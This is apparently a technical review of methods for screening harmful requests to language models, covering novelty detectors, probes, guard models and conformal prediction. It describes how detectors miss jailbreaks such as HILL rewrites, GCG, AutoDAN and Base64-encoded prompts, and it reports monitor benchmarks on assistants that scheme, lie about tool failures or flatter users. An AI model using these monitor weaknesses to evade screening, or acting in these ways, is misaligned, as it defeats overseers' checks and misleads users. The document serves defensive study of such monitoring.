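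T3 nevertheless reached an AUROC of 0.968 on AdvBench. This may be because it can also flag requests that are too close to the middle, or because neighbourhood recall and coverage reflect how closely the harmful prompts resemble one another. The paper doesn't test T3 on AdvBench without these two statistics, so its results can't distinguish between the explanations.

### Detecting harm or detecting the source

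In most of the tests, the harmful examples came from a benchmark and the safe ones from T3's own mixture of chatbot prompts, so a detector could get a high AUROC by recognizing where a text came from. On OffensEval, for instance, it only has to tell tweets from instructions. It might give a harmless tweet the same score as an offensive one, and the test wouldn't show this.

The results for specialist fields have the same weakness. The safe prompts didn't include harmless questions about human resources, for example, so a detector that flagged every mention of payroll would score very well. The language results are even harder to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, the model was trained only on safe English text, but according to the appendix, the language tests used safe prompts from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote in many languages. The tests also had no separate set of safe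 prompts for each language. A detector that flagged everything in unfamiliar languages would therefore get similarly high scores for all of them, so the stable AUROC doesn't show that harmless requests in a language such as Polish would avoid being flagged.

*Forte*, by Ganguly and colleagues, shows that the underlying method is good at recognizing sources. It was used to tell knee scans in one medical study from knee scans in another, and one version had an AUROC of 1.00 in all three comparisons. The paper presents this as a useful way to find differences between scanning protocols that could disrupt a diagnostic model. For a harm detector, the same sensitivity would be a fault. The method doesn't separate every pair of datasets, though. Its AUROC was only 0.593 for ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet.

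In the test on WildGuardMix, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts, the safe examples again came from T3's own mixture. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled either harmful or adversarial, so T3 got credit for flagging harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. T3's AUROC on the human-labelled part of WildGuardMix was 0.862 to 0.888.

The T3 paper does test attacks that resemble safe requests. HILL is a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful instructions as a student's questions, for example by saying that the user is studying chemistry. Trained on 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly, T3 had an AUROC of about 0.98 on 46 HILL prompts. The paper attributes this result to the unusual ways the prompts express harmful intent. But all 46 came from the same rewriting method, so T3 may have detected the method's style. A simple test would be to rewrite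 harmless requests with HILL and check whether T3 flags those too.

In one test, T3 had to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones in the same dataset, hh-rlhf. It failed, with an AUROC of about 0.5, and every other method did about as badly. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, since some preferred replies contain lists of profanities and the two replies in a pair are often almost identical. Their explanation is reasonable, and a rejected reply also isn't necessarily harmful. They conclude that T3 needs carefully chosen safe data, and point out that guard models also fail when their training data differ from the requests they receive. They recommend using T3 to screen for clear outliers and a method that can reason about intent for requests near the boundary.

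OR-Bench is the best evidence that T3 detects more than the source, because the safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark and T3 still had an AUROC above 0.9. An operator who wanted similar results would need thousands of safe requests that sound harmful, which is a more demanding requirement than a sample of ordinary traffic. (The next section describes experiments that measure how much the source of the data affects such results.)

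### Neighbours in the test batch

Neighbourhood recall and coverage account for much of T3's performance. On four benchmarks, T3's reported FPR@95 was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four statistics, but between 21% and 35% with only neighbourhood precision and density. The AUROC fell less, from above 0.99 to between 0.95 and 0.97.

These two statistics help because they compare the reference set with the whole test batch. Suppose the two are the same size and a share π of the batch is harmful. Where test requests are crowded together, their balls are small and contain few reference requests. The average number of reference requests inside the ball of a test request x is about

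k / ((1 − π) + π × p_harm(x)/p_safe(x)).

Blanchard and colleagues proposed learning the denominator from unlabelled traffic. T3 trains only on safe requests, but when it scores a batch, it also uses the harmful requests in that batch, without their labels. This gives it information about p_harm that an ordinary novelty detector doesn't have.

How much information the detector gets depends on π, the fraction of the batch that is harmful. When k = 10 and half the batch is harmful, the ball around a request that is 100 times as common among harmful requests as among safe ones contains about 0.2 reference requests on average. The ball around a request that practically never occurs among harmful ones contains 20 on average, so the difference is easy to detect. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the averages are about 9.1 and 10, and random variation would hide the difference.

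Ganguly and colleagues don't say how they grouped safe and harmful prompts when they computed these statistics. If each benchmark's harmful prompts formed their own batch, π was 1, which is the most favourable case and the one their theorems about harmful prompts assume.

Live requests usually arrive one at a time. A request alone in its batch has no neighbours there, so neighbourhood recall and coverage are undefined. An operator could fill the batch with stored safe requests, but that would make π almost zero. Whether or not the request was harmful, its neighbours would then be safe and its ball would contain about k reference requests on average.

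Waiting for a small batch doesn't solve the problem either. In the speed test, T3 scored 32 texts at a time. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a safe request in a batch of n has an expected neighbourhood recall of k/n. With k = 5, that is 0.025% in a batch of 20,000, half of the main reference set, and 16% in a batch of 32. A detector fitted to the large batch would score every request in the small one as unusual. The operator could refit T3 using batches of 32, but most of those batches would contain no harmful requests, and a batch that did would usually contain only one.

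*Forte* answers this objection. It acknowledges that neighbourhood recall and coverage make its method a two-sample test, which compares two groups of data. It argues that this is usually not a problem in production, because new data mix familiar and unfamiliar items, and cites the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues as a precedent. But live traffic may contain far fewer harmful requests than a benchmark does. In *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry found that typicality methods work for groups of unfamiliar items but not for individual ones.

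Neighbourhood recall and coverage could still help detect waves of similar attacks. If 2,000 people paste the same jailbreak script within an hour, the nearest neighbours of each copy are the other copies, and the ball around each copy probably contains no safe reference request. An operator could look for such clusters in each day's traffic and pass them to a reviewer. A popular harmless prompt would also form a cluster.

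T3 can use only neighbourhood precision and density to score a single request. Ganguly and colleagues report results for these two measures alone on toxic text and a multilingual safety benchmark, but not on the harmful requests in AdvBench, HarmBench or XSTest. The closest comparison in the paper is nearest-neighbour distance, which also scores each request separately. Its AUROC was 0.560 on HarmBench and 0.450 on XSTest.

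## Which detectors catch kinds of harm left out of their training?

Trained classifiers do well on harm that resembles their training data. To test them on other harm, researchers leave a dataset, a type of attack or a kind of harm out of training and then test the classifier on it. Classifiers miss much more in these tests than in ordinary ones. Adding a novelty score catches some of what they miss, but it can also flag unfamiliar harmless requests.

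### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally for a request. It used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in emails, and ordinary text.

Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts into five parts at random and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on all the others and tested on the missing one. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the share of harmful-safe pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

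As in the tests of T3, a probe can succeed in ordinary cross-validation by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only safe ones, so identifying one of these datasets is enough to determine the label. A classifier that Fomin trained to name the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Datasets with both kinds of prompt were also affected. On one that is half harmful, the probe's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from the same dataset and 69.1% when it hadn't.

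Fomin tried seven standard fixes, none of which closed the gap. One removed the 16 directions in the model's internal numbers that best identified the dataset. This made the results 1.75 points worse, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The other fixes, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed the results by between −1 and +0.7 points. Some of what identifies a dataset is probably also evidence of harm. For example, a long role-play script suggests that a prompt came from a jailbreak collection, but it is also a good reason to suspect that the prompt is harmful.

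The probe caught fewer plain harmful requests when its training left out that whole kind of harm than when it left out a single dataset. The benchmark has two datasets of these requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe caught 71.1% of the missing requests when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when Fomin left out both. For jailbreaks, accuracy barely changed, from 70.8% to 69.8%, perhaps because some of the mixed datasets still contained jailbreaks.

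Modelling the density of each class didn't help on left-out datasets. A single-layer detector of MLPM's kind was 76.0% accurate on them, compared with 81.8% for the probe.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar loss for a simpler detector. Its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.82 on six safety collections left out of its training, compared with 0.80 to 0.90 for detectors tested on familiar data. A baseline that used only word frequencies did better than the detector on three of the six collections.

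### Learning the wording instead of the harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied what probes learn from one harmful dataset and one safe one. Across seven language models, the probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points on other datasets, but some of the drops on Dolly, a set of harmless prompts, were as small as 4 points. On AdvBench and HarmBench, all the drops were between 56 and 99 points.

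One probe caught only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, far worse than guessing, so it had learned something misleading. It was trained on a harmful dataset of questions, ForbiddenQuestions, and a safe dataset of instructions, Alpaca. AdvBench also consists of instructions, so the probe would miss these requests if it had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as safe.

A second experiment supports this explanation. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of the prompts as safe. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include the question about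 killing a Python process.

These probes had much narrower training than a real guard model would. With Llama-3.1-8B, they caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on which harmful dataset they were trained on. Fomin's probe used the same language model but was trained on many datasets. It caught 91% of AdvBench, which was not in its training data, but only 43% of HarmBench, so variety helps with some datasets much more than others.

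David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, partly remedy this by adding a short instruction after the user's request. The instruction asks the language model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the model's internal activations at the end of the instruction, which the system then discards so that it doesn't affect the reply. In tests on whole datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC for Llama from 0.898 to 0.936. At a 1% false positive rate, average recall rose from 31% to 51% for Llama and from 18% to 42% for Gemma, but by less than 5 points for Qwen.

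Asking Llama to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved its AUROC almost as much as naming the real classes did, so most of the improvement in ranking came from asking for a classification. But the meaningless labels lowered Llama's recall at a 1% false positive rate by 8 points, so naming the real classes matters for a detector that must rarely raise false alarms. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap or to have shown that the probe detects harmfulness itself. Even with the better instruction, the Llama probe missed about half of the harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets at a 1% false positive rate.

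### New attacks over time

Attacks on a real service may change gradually, whereas leaving out a dataset tests a sudden change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied gradual change in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

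Retraining every week almost removed the problem, even without new human labels. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts itself and was retrained with those labels added to its training data. At a 0.1% false positive rate, its recall over the whole period was 99.7%, the same as with human labels, compared with 95.8% without retraining.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if new attacks look enough like old ones for it to label them correctly. If it labels a new attack as safe, the next round of training reinforces that mistake. The dataset may also make gradual change in attacks look easier to handle than it is, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates filled with different harmful questions.

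The retrained detector did badly on new types of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks from two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, that don't appear in the dataset. It caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks that got a harmful reply. A slower system caught 79% and 51%, respectively. It puts other harmful questions into a suspicious prompt and checks whether a model answers them. Because it needs the model's replies, it is better suited to discovering new attacks than to blocking requests.

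Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter almost always caught the kind of gibberish that GCG produces. A crude novelty score can therefore catch some attacks that a good classifier misses, which is a reason to combine the two.

### Adding novelty scores to a guard model

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this combination on a benchmark called MOOD. Developers train released guard models on huge safety collections, so it is hard to find harm that these models haven't seen. Any new kind that researchers found would probably end up in the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the set leaves out. To check for those failures in the training data, they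 used a language model, which flagged at most 7.8% of the conversations for any one kind. They attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes.

MOOD scores whole conversations, including the assistant's replies. Six of the seven kinds of harm are misbehaviour by the assistant, such as lying about a failed tool or flattering the user excessively. In three of these six, the users' prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so the requests alone would not look unusual to a detector. The jailbreak results are the most relevant to request screening.

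The researchers added two novelty scores to the guard model. One is the perplexity of the conversation under a language model fine-tuned on safe training conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal numbers for the conversation and those for safe training conversations. The combined score is

guard score + λ × novelty score,

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm. They could therefore choose λ without using any of the left-out failures. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

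The table gives recall for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B. The last column is for guard models that don't use novelty scores and were also trained on the other six kinds of failure.

| Left-out failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both | Trained on other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
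| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both novelty scores raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include familiar harm, of which every version caught about 91%. For the seven left-out kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* has slightly different figures. The guard model with only the Mahalanobis score ranks first there, at 46.7%, mainly because recall on lying about tools is 17.4% there instead of 2.7%.

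The novelty scores helped most with jailbreaks, many of which use codes or strange formats. They hardly helped with tool deception and insecure code. A lie about a failed tool may take up only a few words of a long conversation, so averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides it. Feng and colleagues also suggest that a model's internal numbers can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training, much as Li and colleagues objected about image detectors. Yet the Mahalanobis score worked better with the trained guard model's numbers than with the original language model's, so safety training must have made some useful differences clearer.

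The benefit of adding novelty scores varied between models. With both scores, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had a slightly higher average recall than one with 32 billion and no novelty score (36.7% against 36.0%, including familiar harm). But for the largest Gemma model, adding both scores raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The benefit also shrank at a stricter threshold. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the best combination raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average from 33.7% to 36.0%. A service where harmful requests are rare would need a threshold at least that strict.

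More varied training helped more than novelty scores on average, as the last column shows. Part of this improvement comes from overlap between the test sets, since two of them involve deception about tools. But novelty scores did better on jailbreaks, and neither approach caught more than 2% of the insecure code. An operator who can collect examples of more kinds of harm should probably do that first, then check whether adding a novelty score helps.

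### The cost in false alarms

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to see how the detectors treat harmless but unfamiliar ones. The guard model alone flagged none. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis score added. Perplexity looks like the better trade-off here, since it accounts for 15 of the 24 points that the two scores together added on jailbreaks.

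The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis score. The false positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the benchmark stayed at 44.8%.

So few examples can have such a large effect if Swahili conversations all differ from English ones in roughly the same direction. Suppose the centre of the Swahili group is at Mahalanobis distance D from the English mean. Adding n Swahili examples to N English ones stretches the fitted Gaussian in that direction, and the squared distance becomes approximately

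D² / (1 + nD²/N).

With N = 40,000 and n = 20, a distance of 100 falls to about 41. However far away the group started, its new distance can't exceed √(N/n), or about 45. Typical distances in MOOD range from 50 to 100, so the group would no longer stand out.

### Does the repair scale?

Each new kind of harmless request may differ from ordinary traffic in its own direction and so need its own examples. Suppose a service receives a million safe requests a day, and 2% of them belong to 200 unfamiliar kinds with 100 requests each. A detector that flags them all raises 20,000 false alarms a day. Labeling 20 examples of each kind would take a manageable 4,000 labels, and if every repair worked as well as the Swahili one, about 1,500 false alarms a day would remain.

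If the same 20,000 requests belonged to 20,000 different kinds, each appearing once a day, collecting 20 examples of each would take 20 days and 400,000 labels. By then, people would be asking about new things. The repair therefore works best for harmless new requests that come in large groups, such as those in one language or a common file format. Related groups may share a direction and need fewer examples, but Feng and colleagues tested only Swahili.

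The repair can also make harmful requests look normal. Stretching the Gaussian to include harmless Swahili also brings harmful Swahili closer to it, so the guard model has to tell the two apart. MOOD can't test whether it does, because it contains no harmful Swahili conversations. A guard model that flags no harmless Swahili may never flag Swahili at all. Before adding a new group to the reference data, an operator should test the guard model on harmful requests from that group.

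### Using novelty to decide when to retrain

A novelty score can also be used to choose which requests to retrain a detector on, instead of blocking them. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small classifier built on GPT-2. The researchers were motivated by a test in which Llama Guard caught 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12 after they encoded the prompts in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

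AdaptiveGuard scores a prompt's novelty by its Mahalanobis distance to the safe mean or the unsafe mean, whichever is closer. An unusually high score triggers an update to a small set of added parameters. In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the novelty score detected jailbreaks with 95.5% recall and 96.8% precision (an F1 of 96.1%). AdaptiveGuard then needed a median of two updates to reach its best recall on each type of attack, compared with four for Llama Guard, and its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

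The jailbreaks were more familiar than this suggests, because Yang and colleagues had trained on 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unusual input. They had also kept the ordinary training prompts under 100 characters, so a long jailbreak template might stand out because of its length alone, as spam did in Saghir's experiment.

The experiment also didn't test harmless prompts of unfamiliar kinds. The reported precision and recall imply that the score flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about 2.7% of the prompts that triggered an update would be jailbreaks. In the experiment, every update used a real jailbreak. A live system would have to find out which of the unusual prompts were harmful. If it assumed they all were, it would soon learn to block harmless prompts that were merely unusual, such as those written in Swahili.

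*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the security company Sangfor that leaves this judgement to people. The system scores each conversation by its average cosine distance to the 10 nearest training examples and keeps those above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores. It then groups similar conversations and sends reviewers only the groups of at least 30. The reviewers decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. In the invented example with 200 unfamiliar kinds, they would judge about 200 groups instead of 20,000 requests.

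When reviewers confirm a new kind of harm, the system generates harmful and harmless examples on the same subject. For gambling, the harmless ones include text that discourages it. The classifier then cannot rely on topic alone, so it is less likely to block a whole subject or allow all of it.

This process misses harmful requests that are too rare to form a group of 30. Ming and colleagues write that such gaps are found mainly through customers, and they rely on staff to find new jailbreak techniques because they consider automatic detection unreliable. They also criticize AdaptiveGuard's trigger because harmful requests that look like ordinary traffic may never set it off. Their own score may detect a new subject in plain wording, but it would probably miss the request about a grandmother's savings.

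## How does conformal prediction turn scores into sets of labels?

Conformal prediction chooses the thresholds for a detector's scores and comes with a proof about error rates. It tests each label separately for a request and returns the labels that pass, so the resulting set can contain "safe", "harmful", both or neither.

### From scores to a set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, requires a trained detector, a calibration set of n labelled requests not used in training, and an error level α, such as 5%. It also requires a nonconformity score s(x, y), which measures how badly request x fits label y. For a guard model that outputs a probability of harm, a common choice is 1 minus the probability of the label. A request with a 0.9 probability of harm then scores 0.1 for "harmful" and 0.9 for "safe".

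The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute each calibration request's score for its true label.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new request x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose there are nine calibration requests and α is 20%. Then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score. If the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.40 and 0.85, the threshold is 0.40. In the invented table at the start, the question about killing a Python process had a harm score of 0.72. If that is its probability of harm, the label "harmful" scores 0.28 and "safe" scores 0.72. Only "harmful" is within the threshold, so the set is {harmful}. This set is wrong because the question is safe, but the method allows such mistakes for up to 20% of requests.

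### Why the coverage holds

The proof uses only the order of the scores. Add the new request's score for its true label to the nine calibration scores, which makes ten. If the ten requests are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. When it is, at most seven calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the eighth smallest of them, and the true label passes. In general, the coverage is at least

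k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

and ties between scores can only raise it. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives this proof in a few lines and credits the result to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues.

The argument holds for any detector, however inaccurate, and any data distribution, as long as the data are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails when the requests people send change, which a later section covers.

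The 95% in this guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new request. An operator, however, draws one calibration set and then screens millions of requests with the resulting threshold. The actual coverage for those requests may be 93% or 97%, and it stays there until the operator calibrates again.

The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular request either. Coverage of 95% overall could mean 99% for cooking questions and 60% for questions about bank accounts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that this limit is unavoidable when inputs vary continuously, as embeddings do. A method that guaranteed 95% coverage for every input, whatever the distribution, would have to include every label at least 95% of the time, even labels plainly wrong for that input.

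### When harm is rare

If 1% of requests are harmful, a detector that always answers {safe} has 99% coverage and catches nothing. It meets a 95% target easily.

A real detector with a single threshold can fail in almost the same way. Suppose the calibration set has 9,999 requests, 100 of them harmful, and α is 5%. The threshold is the 9,500th smallest score, which leaves 499 requests above it. If the guard model is less confident on harmful requests than on safe ones, all 100 harmful requests could be among those 499.

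Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured this on 15 datasets where one class is rarer than the other, including card fraud, medical records and industrial faults. With a 90% target and one threshold, the sets contained the true label for an average of only 30.5% of rare-class cases. For truck braking system failures, which made up 1.7% of the records, the figure was below 1% with some models. None of the datasets concerned content moderation, but the imbalance between the classes alone causes the problem.

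An operator could keep the single threshold and make α much smaller. If a share π of requests is harmful, the miss rate among them can't exceed α/π, so with π = 1%, an α of 0.05% would keep the miss rate to at most 5%. But a smaller α also loosens the test for safe requests, so many of them would get the label "harmful" as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this kind of strategy trivial because it is simply more cautious about everything.

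### A threshold for each label

Label-conditional conformal prediction, often called Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate threshold for each label, using only the calibration requests with that label. With 99 harmful calibration requests and a 5% error level, k = 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold for "harmful" is the 95th smallest of their scores. A new harmful request's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with those 99, so its set includes "harmful" with a probability of at least 95%, regardless of how common harmful requests are in the traffic.

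In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, separate thresholds raised average coverage of the rare class from 30.5% to 92.2%. The average set also grew from 1.04 labels to 1.36. The share of cases that didn't get exactly one label rose from 12.5% to 38.3%.

To see all four possible answers, take the nonconformity score for a label to be the distance from the request to the nearest stored example with that label. The stored examples must be separate from the calibration requests. Suppose the 95th smallest of the 99 harmful scores is 0.42. Suppose also that the operator has 999 safe calibration requests and chooses an error level of 1% for the safe label. The threshold for that label is then the 990th smallest safe score, say 0.55.

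| Request | Score for "safe" | Score for "harmful" | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give me a recipe for lentil soup | 0.12 | 0.71 | {safe} |
| Write a text message that tricks a pensioner into sending me his bank code | 0.61 | 0.15 | {harmful} |
| How can I read the messages on my daughter's phone? | 0.24 | 0.31 | {safe, harmful} |
| A question in Faroese about boiling potatoes | 0.78 | 0.83 | neither |

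The phone question is 0.24 from the nearest safe example, within the limit of 0.55. It is 0.31 from the nearest harmful example, within the limit of 0.42, so its set contains both labels. The Faroese question is too far from both kinds of example, so its set is empty. The sets distinguish these two cases, which a single score near 0.5 can't do. An operator can ask the parent for more context on the phone question and collect more data for the Faroese question.

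The guarantee a service gets depends on how it uses the prediction sets. If it flags every request whose set contains "harmful", its recall is at least 95% on average over calibration sets. If it flags only requests whose set lacks "safe", its false positive rate is at most 1% on average. No single rule gets both guarantees. The first rule flags the phone question, whose set contains both labels, but the second lets it through.

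### How many harmful examples calibration takes

The threshold is finite only if k is no larger than n, which requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples of the label. A 5% miss rate therefore needs at least 19 harmful examples, a 1% rate needs 99, and a 0.1% rate needs 999. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and every set includes the label, as *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) explains. The guarantee still holds, but only because the detector never rules out the harmful label for any request.

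A 0.1% miss rate requires at least 999 harmful examples. With exactly 999, the threshold is the largest of their scores, so one bizarre or mislabelled example can put "harmful" into nearly every set. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, finding 999 of them in ordinary traffic also means labelling about a million requests. An operator would probably take them from user reports or public benchmarks instead, which makes it doubtful that they are exchangeable with future harmful requests.

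The number of examples also determines how far the actual coverage strays from its average. If the requests are independent draws and no scores are tied, the coverage that a calibration set produces follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its standard deviation is about

√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

With 99 calibration examples and a 5% error level, the standard deviation of coverage is 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of such calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and about 1 in 40 gives coverage below 90%. The standard deviation falls to 0.7 points with 999 examples and to 0.2 with 9,999. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the general point that the standard guarantee fixes only the mean of the coverage distribution, while the lower tail shows how often a calibration set gives coverage well below that mean.

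An operator can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a more cautious threshold. With 99 examples, taking the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th gives coverage of at least 95% for about 96% of calibration sets. It also raises average coverage to 98%, so more safe requests get "harmful" in their sets. This protection requires many more examples when the target miss rate is very low. With 999 examples and a target of 0.1%, about 14% of calibration sets produce a miss rate more than twice the target. To be 95% sure of staying under 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 harmful examples.

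### What an empty set means

The Faroese question got an empty set because the score measured its distance to each label's examples separately. With a guard model's probabilities it would probably have got {safe}. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, explain the difference using Bayes' rule:

p(label | x) = p(x | label) × p(label) / p(x).

Dividing by p(x) removes information about how rare the request is. Suppose the Faroese question has a density of 10⁻⁹ among safe requests and 10⁻¹¹ among harmful ones, and the two classes are equally common. The probability that it is safe is then 0.99, even though the detector was trained on almost nothing like it.

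Hechtlinger and colleagues therefore use p(x | label) as the score. They fit a density estimator to each label and include a label if the request's density under it is at least a threshold t. They set each label's threshold so that a share 1 − α of its calibration examples pass. If t is 10⁻⁵ for both labels, the Faroese question gets neither label. This combines the two designs, because the detector measures novelty relative to each label and conformal prediction sets the cut-offs. Only the order of the densities has to be right, not their values, so crude estimates such as nearest-neighbour distances can work.

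A guard model's probabilities can also produce empty sets, but for ambiguous requests. Suppose the score is 1 minus the label's probability, and the threshold is 0.3 for "safe" and 0.4 for "harmful". The set then includes "safe" if the probability of harm is at most 0.3, and "harmful" if it is at least 0.6. A request with a 0.45 probability of harm gets an empty set, even though both labels are plausible. If the two thresholds add up to 1 or more, requests in the middle get both labels and no request gets an empty set. Because such a detector can produce empty sets or two-label sets but not both, it can never give all four answers.

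Singh and colleagues use this kind of score but interpret an empty set as a sign of an atypical or out-of-distribution case. If Hechtlinger and colleagues are right, this interpretation is a mistake. It does little damage in Singh and colleagues' system, which sends both ambiguous and unfamiliar cases to a person. It would matter in a service that asked users to clarify ambiguous requests and sent only unfamiliar ones to specialists.

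Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their density-based sets on ImageNet, with one density for each of its 1,000 categories. All 100 images of random noise, an easy case, got the empty set even with α at 1%. A photograph of a boxing match, a sport with no category in the dataset, got the empty set only when α was at least 55%, a level at which the sets are expected to omit the true label for more than half of ordinary images. All 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock got the empty set at an α of 50%, but so did about a quarter of ordinary images. As in the benchmarks of unfamiliar images, cases closer to the known categories were difficult to detect.

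Separate densities also ignore what distinguishes one label from another. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, simulated two classes that differ in only one of ten features, plus a group of outliers. Density-based sets contained only the correct label for 57% of the familiar cases and were empty for 46% of the outliers. Sets built by comparing each class with the familiar data as a whole contained only the correct label for 94% of the familiar cases, but were empty for only 20% of the outliers.

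Their own method, BCOPS, compares each class with the unlabelled data that the detector has to judge. For class k, a classifier learns to tell that class's training examples from the new data, which amounts to estimating

f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_new(x)),

where f_k is the density of the class and f_new is the density of the new data. Label-conditional thresholds then decide which classes enter the set. In the simulation, BCOPS gave 95% of familiar cases the correct single label and 84% of outliers the empty set.

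The more impressive test used records of network connections. Guan and Tibshirani trained on normal connections and two common kinds of attack, then added other kinds of attack to the test data. BCOPS assigned the empty set to 97.3% of the unseen attacks. For both normal connections and familiar attacks, its sets contained the true label more than 99.9% of the time. An ordinary random forest classified more than half of the unseen attacks as normal.

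But the unseen attacks made up about 3.5% of the new data, so BCOPS had thousands of unlabelled examples of them to learn from. It would have much less to learn from if harmful requests were rare, as would T3's batch statistics and Blanchard and colleagues' method. BCOPS also needs a batch of new data, and Guan and Tibshirani leave single new observations to future work.

### Conformal p-values from safe requests

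An operator with no harmful examples can still calibrate a novelty detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the case where all the calibration data are normal. For a new request, the p-value is

(1 + the number of calibration requests at least as unusual as the new one) / (n + 1).

Suppose 4 out of 9,999 safe calibration requests are at least as unusual as a new request. The new request's p-value is then 5/10,000, or 0.0005. If the service flags requests with p-values of 0.001 or less, it flags at most 0.1% of safe requests on average, by the same rank argument as before. The same test decides whether "safe" enters a prediction set, since the set excludes that label exactly when its p-value is α or less.

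The p-value limits false alarms but gives no information about recall, because it is calculated without harmful requests. Random scores would limit false alarms equally well, but at a false alarm rate of 0.1% they would also flag only 0.1% of harmful requests. In the earlier bank example, conformal calibration would have confirmed the detector's 5% false positive rate but would not have shown that it caught only 2% of the harm.

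Bates and colleagues focus mainly on organizations that have only one calibration set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. They construct p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets instead of only on average. These p-values are more conservative, so tests that use them sometimes detect fewer outliers.

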